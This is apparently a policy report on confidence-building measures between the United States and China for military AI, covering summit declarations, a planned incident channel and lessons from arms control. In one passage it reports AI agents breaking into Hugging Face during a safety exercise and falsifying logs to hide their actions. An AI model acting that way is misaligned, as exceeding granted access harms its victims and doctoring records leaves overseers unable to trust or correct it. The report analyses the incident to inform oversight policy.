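| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China | Voluntary | None |
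| Lima statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | United States and China | Political statement | None |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 votes for, with Russia and North Korea against | Recommendation | Invitation to submit views |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, without the United States or China | Voluntary | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Political statement | None published |
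| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Oral | None |

### Declarations open to many states

The Dutch and South Korean governments held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Its Call to Action encourages governments to draw up national strategies for military AI and to keep people responsible for its use. The hosts did not invite Russia. China signed, probably because its armed forces were already prepared to do everything in the call.

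Washington used the same summit to present a text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version came out that November with ten measures. States that endorse it undertake, among other things, to:

- review whether new weapons that use AI are lawful
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- train staff so that they do not accept a system's output uncritically
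- test each system for a well-defined use, throughout its service life
- keep the means to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to compare how they were carrying out the measures. The declaration lacks the participants that matter most for a CBM. Most members are allies or partners of the United States, such as Australia and Canada, which were never likely to mistake each other's stray drones for an attack.

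The measures could still make accidents rarer if members carried them out, but the declaration has no procedure for checking whether they do. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 came from the country that wrote the declaration, and it was the kind of failure that the clauses on training and well-defined uses should prevent.

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went further than the first. Its Blueprint for Action calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, while China sent a delegation but declined to endorse the document.

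At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States also declined to endorse the text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their rivals carry on. Endorsements had fallen from about 60 to 35 as the texts grew more detailed. The detail may have put some states off, but the change of government in Washington is at least as good an explanation, and three summits are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

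### The United Nations and the Geneva talks

UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI are only recommendations. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India against, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it did the same for military AI more broadly, on a proposal from the Netherlands and South Korea. Most states support these resolutions, but some of those with the most advanced programmes have been moving away from the majority. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons. Both countries also opposed a new resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions.

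The talks that could lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under a 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of government experts, which includes the United States, Russia, China and India, has met there since 2017. Its 2023 mandate is to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it should be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

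The group's draft takes a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration and area of use and by requiring human judgement and control. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia, India and the United States have long argued that existing law is sufficient.

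China has supported a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can extend its own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict them.

The group works by consensus, so any participant can block a text, and a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it. The draft also deals with how militaries use weapons against their enemies, so even if every state accepted it, a navy whose drone strayed would have no new duty to tell the neighbouring state.

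### Geneva and Lima, 2024

China and the United States agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and they met in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says an official from the White House's National Security Council and a State Department envoy led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side.

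The US and Chinese delegations came to the talks with different purposes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts to discuss military uses while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington saw the talks as specialised work on AI safety and risk, while Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. It says Beijing had approached earlier climate talks the same way. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

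Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included a clause on nuclear weapons. One possible reason for the change is that the bilateral statement put China on an equal footing with the United States, while endorsing the blueprint meant accepting a text that American allies had helped to write.

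The Lima wording is also narrower than the blueprint's, which covers actions that inform a nuclear decision and so would include the analysis of radar and satellite data. Under the Lima wording, software could draw up the warning, rank the options and recommend one, as long as a person made the decision. Most of the danger from decision aids arises before that point, since a president with ten minutes to act on a false warning controls the decision but has been badly misinformed.

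Neither leader announced any way to check the statement, and one would be hard to devise, since no foreign inspector could see who or what takes part in a nuclear decision. The statement is still useful as a public standard, because an officer in either country who opposes automating a launch system can now cite his own head of state.

The Geneva channel lapsed when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to how the American side had staffed the channel. No further official AI talks took place for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development. Xiao works at a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

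### Why notification became urgent

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, published a brief confirmation that set no date for them. Events that summer gave the talks a specific problem to address.

In July nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a report on the planned hotline by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the agents ran on OpenAI's models, had been taking part in a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

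No army was involved in either case, but the intrusions matter for military CBMs because a victim may not be able to tell such an intrusion from a state attack. The traffic comes from a rival's country, the intruder is skilled, and the logs have been altered. Investigators would normally take altered logs as a sign of intent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

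The owner of an AI system may also learn that it carried out an attack only after the victim has discovered the attack. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Had the victim been a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would have spent a week deciding how to respond while the US government honestly denied any knowledge.

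### One channel, two texts

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The proposal did not address the dispute over American limits on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced that they had agreed.

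Each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
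| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI". The difference doesn't matter as long as both governments mean the same technology, but researchers also use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to avoid reporting a crude navigation failure could therefore argue that it was not an SI incident, a stronger argument than some Russia made about the European exercise rules.

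More importantly, both texts describe a channel that the two governments have agreed to set up but that does not yet exist, and neither text defines an incident or mentions armed forces. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a summary by China's state news agency, lists AI among the eight outcomes and the planned military memorandum on crisis communication as an addition to them. Officers from both militaries discuss the memorandum in their own working group, while Bessent has handled the AI talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng. A software malfunction in a military drone could fall under both arrangements or neither.

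Trump set limits at once, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not intend to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel for incidents does not need much shared technology, but it does need a government to admit that one of its leading systems has failed, which is awkward for a president who says his country leads by at least a year.

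### What the channel lacked

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him as saying that it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about how far American and Chinese interests coincide.

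By late November the public still did not know how the channel would work.

Nobody has set a threshold for which incidents count. Berkowitz (2026) noted this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the announcement, and it was still true two months later. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would start with an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's test, an agent that quietly copied files from a defence ministry might go unreported, although that is the intrusion most likely to look like espionage.

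EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would run the channel or what would follow an alert. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel probably needs both technicians, who can recognise a malfunctioning agent, and ministers, who can call off a retaliation but may not understand the evidence. The 2024 Geneva meeting went badly partly because each side sent only one of the two.

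Neither September text requires the side that receives a message to answer it, which has been the usual weakness of American crisis lines to Beijing. This matters less for warnings, since a government that learns of a stray agent benefits even if it doesn't reply, but a question is of little use without an answer. Victims may need to ask questions because they can notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did in July before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. EconoTimes describes Bessent's idea as prompt warnings by each side about serious incidents involving "its models", but a victim would also need to be able to ask whether an intruder belonged to the other side.

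Private firms run most of the systems that could cause such an incident, so a government can pass on only what they tell it. Triolo says the United States and China would each have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home before the two governments could agree on what to tell each other. American companies would also want assurance that what they report to their own regulator would not reach a Chinese competitor. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

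The effects of these gaps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that developers recognise their own agents in time in half of all incidents and report 80% of those to their government, officials pass on half of what they hear, and the other side believes 90% of what it receives. Then 18% of incidents would be explained through the channel (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). In the earlier model, where an agreement ends at the first unexplained incident, this would make the agreement last only about a fifth longer. If developers recognised every one of their agents in time, the share would double to 36%, so rules for companies may matter as much as the hotline between the capitals.

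Ten weeks after the September 2026 announcement, neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said that the AI channel was open or that the dialogue's November session had taken place as planned. Washington and Moscow opened their first hotline about ten weeks after agreeing on it in 1963, though the comparison is a little unfair because the AI channel, unlike a teleprinter link, needs a definition of what it is for. On 3 December The Korea Times reported that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, so a further announcement was possible.

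### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit there. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's remark that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Trump mentioned "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation, along with farm goods and energy. Neither account mentions military decisions or the incident channel.

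The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration of four short paragraphs, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. They did not mention AI, although it was directly relevant, or repeat the Lima commitment to human control, which Russia has never joined. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

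The claim of an agreement on military AI came from Bessent the next day, in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. VOA confirmed that no written statement released after the talks contains it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length, and he described the agreement in three ways that do not mean the same thing:

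- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Read literally, the first would cover almost everything an army does with AI, including air-defence systems that must fire within seconds. The second leaves small actions to machines, such as a drone shooting at another drone. Hardly any army could break the third, because no government launches a major operation without somebody ordering it. The third would permit a campaign in which software chose every target after a general had approved the start.

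All three also depend on what "involved" means. The attempt to board the Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have complied because people took part throughout, even though they relied on a chatbot's error. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war.

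TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. China has not publicly contradicted Bessent, and Xi's remark about human control fits his account, but it could also fit a much vaguer conversation that Bessent later made sound more definite. Beijing accepted a written sentence on nuclear decisions in 2024, so the lack of one in 2026 suggests that the two sides either did not try to write one or could not agree on the wording.

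Leaving the understanding unwritten can reasonably be defended. A precise text would have taken months of negotiation between two militaries that are automating fast, and it would have encouraged each to build right up to its limits. An oral understanding between leaders can at least guide their own officials. But if Xi's officers never receive an order that reflects it, it can guide only the American side.

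### Seeds or symbols

Optimism about these commitments rests largely on precedent. The Helsinki rule was poorly observed, but compulsory inspections followed within eleven years. The United States and China began in 1998 with an agreement to meet and added rules of behaviour in 2014. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, draws on such cases to argue that the two countries can keep up a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain from it. It proposes that officials agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Such reviews made the 1972 naval agreement work.

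Some recent events support this view. Trump's government abandoned the Geneva channel but returned to the idea within 18 months, which suggests that the need is not limited to one political party. The talks also continued after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November. Beijing objected, but the Shenzhen meeting took place three days later, and both leaders spoke about AI. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press (in a report carried by ABC News) that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September looked like an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents.

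The pessimistic view is that governments make these statements because they give up nothing by doing so. The Lima statement did not require either country to change a weapon, and the Shenzhen understanding, at least in its narrowest form, would not either. China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website on relations between the two countries, was sceptical about an earlier round of talks. It judged an AI incidents hotline to be of questionable value because earlier crisis lines had worked so badly, and it expected parallel statements to be hard to verify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

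Precedent does not settle the argument, because the agreements that grew did so under particular circumstances. The Helsinki signatories scheduled follow-up conferences, so diplomats had to return to a weak text every few years, but real progress came only after Moscow decided it wanted better relations. The 1998 agreement gained rules only after 16 years, and dangerous intercepts were most frequent after that. A thin agreement therefore seems most useful as a starting point for when political leaders later want more. It has to survive until then, with a date for the next meeting and officials whose job is to attend. The September texts set one date, in November 2026, and no schedule after it.

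## Which conditions made agreements last, and which AI commitments meet them

Political scientists have compared many agreements between rivals, but mostly arms control agreements rather than CBMs. A government that gives up tanks takes a bigger risk than one that announces an exercise, so arms control should fail more often. The research is still useful because it covers which promises last between states that distrust each other, and how much each side must reveal before the other believes it.

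### Weapons ceilings and closed areas in Europe

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, studied agreements on non-nuclear forces that European rivals have made since the First World War. One of his comparisons covers 22 of them. He scored each for success, mainly by how long it lasted and whether its members later fought each other, and counted 13 full successes, five partial ones and four failures. He then recorded whether each agreement had any of four features:

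- an outside body, such as a peacekeeping force, that helps to carry it out
- limits on how many weapons a country may own in total
- an area closed to certain forces or weapons
- great-power rivals among its members.

His method, qualitative comparative analysis, groups agreements with the same combination of features and checks whether they had the same outcome. It works for sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics.

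By Lippert's scores, only two of the eight agreements that set weapons ceilings between great-power rivals succeeded fully, compared with six of the seven great-power agreements without them. Agreements to demilitarise an area did better. Norway's Spitsbergen and Finland's Åland islands have stayed demilitarised for about a century without an outside body to supervise them. Outside bodies seem to matter more between smaller rivals. All five of the agreements that had one succeeded fully, and neither of the two without one did.

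The Himalayan record fits this pattern, since India and China never set the numbers for their force ceilings but have kept their buffer zones. However, the pattern does not always hold, as the agreements on Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015 have identical features and only the last failed. The scores are also debatable, because the Georgian ceasefire counts as a full success although Russian forces never returned to their pre-war positions.

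In another comparison, of 29 agreements, Lippert asked when the stronger side accepts a loss of relative military power. It did so in only seven. He expected this to happen when the stronger side was short of money, saw its region as calm and thought the military balance unstable. His predictions were right in 23 cases, but always predicting no loss would have been right in 22, so the theory adds little. The low number of concessions does show that rivals mostly sign agreements that preserve what they already have. They have little to preserve in military AI, because the balance shifts with each new generation of systems.

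### What inspectors also see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspectors who check for cheating also see things that would help their own side in a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors.

Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. Cheating that comes to light ends the deal, and the cheater loses a reward worth up to S, which the two sides can afford because they save the cost of an arms race. G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught. Leaving out a factor that discounts future payoffs, the watched state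 will comply if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher needs an 11% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, the watcher needs a 31% chance. Weapons that a state can produce quickly therefore need much closer monitoring, which is a problem for agreements on software. But if cheating gains the cheater almost nothing, as with many CBMs, the right-hand side falls below zero and the deal needs no monitoring.

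Openness also has an upper limit, because the more there is, the more the monitoring state learns about the other side's weaknesses. At some point it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. If the monitoring state needs more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

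The model leaves out false alarms, a central problem for CBMs. Its watcher can miss cheating but never mistakes innocent behavior for cheating. Much routine friction consists of false alarms, so a real agreement probably needs more openness than the model suggests, enough to confirm compliance as well as detect cheating.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find which ones make this problem worse. They counted some more than once because their character changed over time, giving 29 cases. They rated how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions of each technology, and how many uses it has. A technology with many uses is riskier to open to inspection, because an inspector who looks at one use learns about the others.

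| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, such as warships. Agreements relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones since 2006. Almost no agreements |

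Anti-satellite weapons belong to the last group. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Inspections could in principle have shown what each spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other American systems. The only agreement in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective verification.

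Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group because armies and companies use it for almost everything and its purpose is hidden in code. This is their forecast rather than a result of their study. Their cases include only technologies that are weapons or carry them, whereas AI mostly improves other equipment.

Like Horowitz and Scharre, they suggest rules on behaviour instead of limits on possession. A government could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious drawback for anyone who fears a surprise attack. It matters less when a drone comes too close to a ship, since an early breach is usually a near miss and governments can deal with it at their next meeting.

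### Checking claims about AI without opening the system

Recent technical work tries to avoid the choice between secrecy and inspection. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways for states to check rules on large AI projects. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A simplified example shows the idea:

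1. A developer records a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code that would change if anybody altered the model.
2. Both sides agree on tests and run them on a sealed computer that releases only the results.
3. Devices in the data centre confirm that the model in use has the same fingerprint.

The rival learns that the developer tested the model in use, but not how the model works. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have not yet built some of this technology or tested it against a determined cheat.

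These methods are for data centres with thousands of advanced chips, and such sites are large and hard to hide. The methods would do little to verify most military promises. A drone can run its software on a small chip, and its owner can replace that software an hour before a patrol. A fingerprint cannot show whether an officer considered a recommendation or approved it without reading it.

Governments would also need people who can do the checking, because a government that cannot examine its own companies' models thoroughly has little to show a rival. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article by Lee and Hedlin, puts the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre at only 15 million dollars. The British counterpart has almost 90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released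 one.

### Six candidate conditions

The earlier cases suggest six conditions that help a CBM last. For each condition, at least one case supports it and one is hard to square with it.

- **Conduct that outsiders can see.** American and Soviet crews could watch each other follow the 1972 naval rules, but dangerous Chinese intercepts were just as visible and still became more frequent.
- **An agreed line or threshold.** Without a map of the Line of Actual Control, India and China could each claim to be complying, but Russia used the Vienna Document's exact thresholds to stay just below them.
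- **Regular review by professionals.** The American-Soviet naval review survived the invasion of Afghanistan, but Beijing cancelled similar meetings in 2022, when intercepts were most frequent.
- **Routine use in calm times.** Indian and Pakistani generals who spoke nearly every week could quickly arrange a ceasefire in May 2025, but the leaders' hotline between Washington and Moscow has lasted since 1963 without routine use.
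- **Low military cost.** India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every January for over thirty years, but India and China have never announced a hotline between their headquarters, which would cost them little.
- **A way to answer violations without ending the agreement.** The protest procedure of 1972 coped with Soviet harassment in 1983, but members of the Open Skies Treaty answered limits with limits and still lost the United States and Russia.

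In the strained cases, Beijing wanted American patrols to stop, Moscow wanted to exercise without foreign observers, and Washington under Trump no longer wanted Open Skies. The conditions protect an agreement against accidents and misunderstandings, but much less against a government that wants what the agreement prevents. A low military burden comes closest to dealing with this, but the burden changes over time, and a rule that suited Moscow in 1990 was constraining it by 2014.

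Some of the conditions may also be results of an agreement's success. Governments that value an agreement send officers to its meetings, so regular meetings may reflect commitment without producing it. The 1980 naval review is evidence that meetings can do more than reflect commitment, because the duty to hold it helped persuade reluctant American officials to go. But a single case is weak evidence, and a list of conditions drawn from a dozen cases will naturally fit those cases.

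Critics of arms control object most to the last condition, since a government that refuses to end an agreement over violations may come to ignore them. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the process. The US exit from Open Skies is a counterexample, but the worry is reasonable. Molander's limit on forgiveness addresses this worry in principle, since a state can let some breaches pass and still ensure that cheating brings no net gain. In practice, the procedure needs a penalty that the offender notices, and a protest note may not be enough.

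The list does not include timing. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements. This would help explain when governments sign agreements, but not why they keep them.

### Five AI commitments against the six conditions

The table applies the conditions to five undertakings. The verdicts are this report's judgement, based on public statements up to early December 2026, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. The rules for autonomous vehicles are only a proposal, so their column describes what they could offer if the United States and China added them to their existing naval and air rules.

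| Condition | Human control of nuclear use | Human involvement in military decisions | AI incident channel | Rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles (proposed) | Exchange of testing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conduct | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Agreed line or threshold | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Regular professional review | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Routine use | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
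| Low military cost | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Way to answer violations | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The rules for vehicles meet the most conditions, but they are the only item in the table that the two governments have not announced in any form.

**Human control of nuclear use.** The Lima statement calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not over the warnings and advice that lead up to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how a Soviet early-warning system signaled an American attack one night in 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of passing on the alarm. If he had passed it on and Soviet leaders had fired, the launch would have complied with the Lima wording, because people would have made every decision.

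States give up little by promising to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions if they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack. Horowitz expects states without that confidence, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate. China, France, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of these decisions. The Lima statement meets few of the conditions for a lasting agreement, but this matters less than it would for a patrol rule, because there are no daily incidents to wear it down. It is more likely to fail all at once, after a government has stopped observing it without any outsider noticing.

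The commitment to human involvement in military decisions has no written text, so nobody can identify a breach. How much a military would give up by complying depends on which of Bessent's versions applies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries, and requiring a person at every step would reduce that speed.

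Having an officer check each planned strike could take little staff time. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, so at ten minutes per target the checks would take about 57 hours a day, or about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. The ten-minute delay would rarely matter for a strike on a building, but it would matter a great deal for an air-defence system that has seconds to stop a missile. A rule limited to planned strikes on fixed targets would therefore be easier to keep than any of Bessent's three versions, although foreign governments still could not check whether it was being followed.

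**The AI incident channel.** On 12 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as "proposed". The incidents it would cover are only partly visible, since the victim of an intrusion may detect it but cannot tell whether the other government knew and kept quiet. The dialogue had a session due in November but no published schedule after that.

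Both governments would have trouble supplying the channel with information. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not oblige them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline. The US government may therefore not learn of an incident at all. The Chinese government has broad power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry ministry and several other bodies, so a report may reach an office that does not run the channel.

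Neither government has announced what it would do if it discovered that the other had failed to report an incident. Suspending the channel would be self-defeating, but the two sides could agree to hold a special meeting within a fixed number of days. The 1998 maritime agreement provides for such meetings but sets no deadline, and those in 2001 and 2009 were held about five months after the incidents.

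**Rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles.** Crews can see how close a drone comes, encounters happen often, and the annual session under the 1998 agreement could review them. Exact rules may also suit drones better than crews. The 1972 agreement told captains to keep "well clear", but software can follow a limit of 500 metres, and recordings from both sides would show whether it did. Existing procedures allow protests but do not cover cases where a navy seizes or rams a drone.

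Beijing would give up the most under the rules, because it would lose leverage over American patrols. Horowitz thinks an agreement of this kind would work best in peacetime, and he credits the 1972 agreement with only a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict. So even a commitment that did well on all six conditions might prevent only a modest number of crises.

**Exchange of testing practice.** Bessent expects the United States and China to share testing methods and best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Specialists would have a regular reason to meet because companies keep releasing new models. But neither side could see whether the other used what it had learned.

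Because better testing can also give a rival better weapons, Horowitz suggests looking for an AI equivalent of the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which make it safer without making it more destructive. He admits that nobody yet knows what that equivalent would be. The two governments may also have little to exchange. Lee and Hedlin say the White House accord appears to leave most safety testing to the companies, and that China has no specialised central body like the American testing centre.

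The exchange does have an advantage over the incident channel when one side breaks its commitment. A government that receives nothing useful can withhold its own contributions until the other side resumes. This response is proportionate, and both governments keep the line they would need in a crisis.
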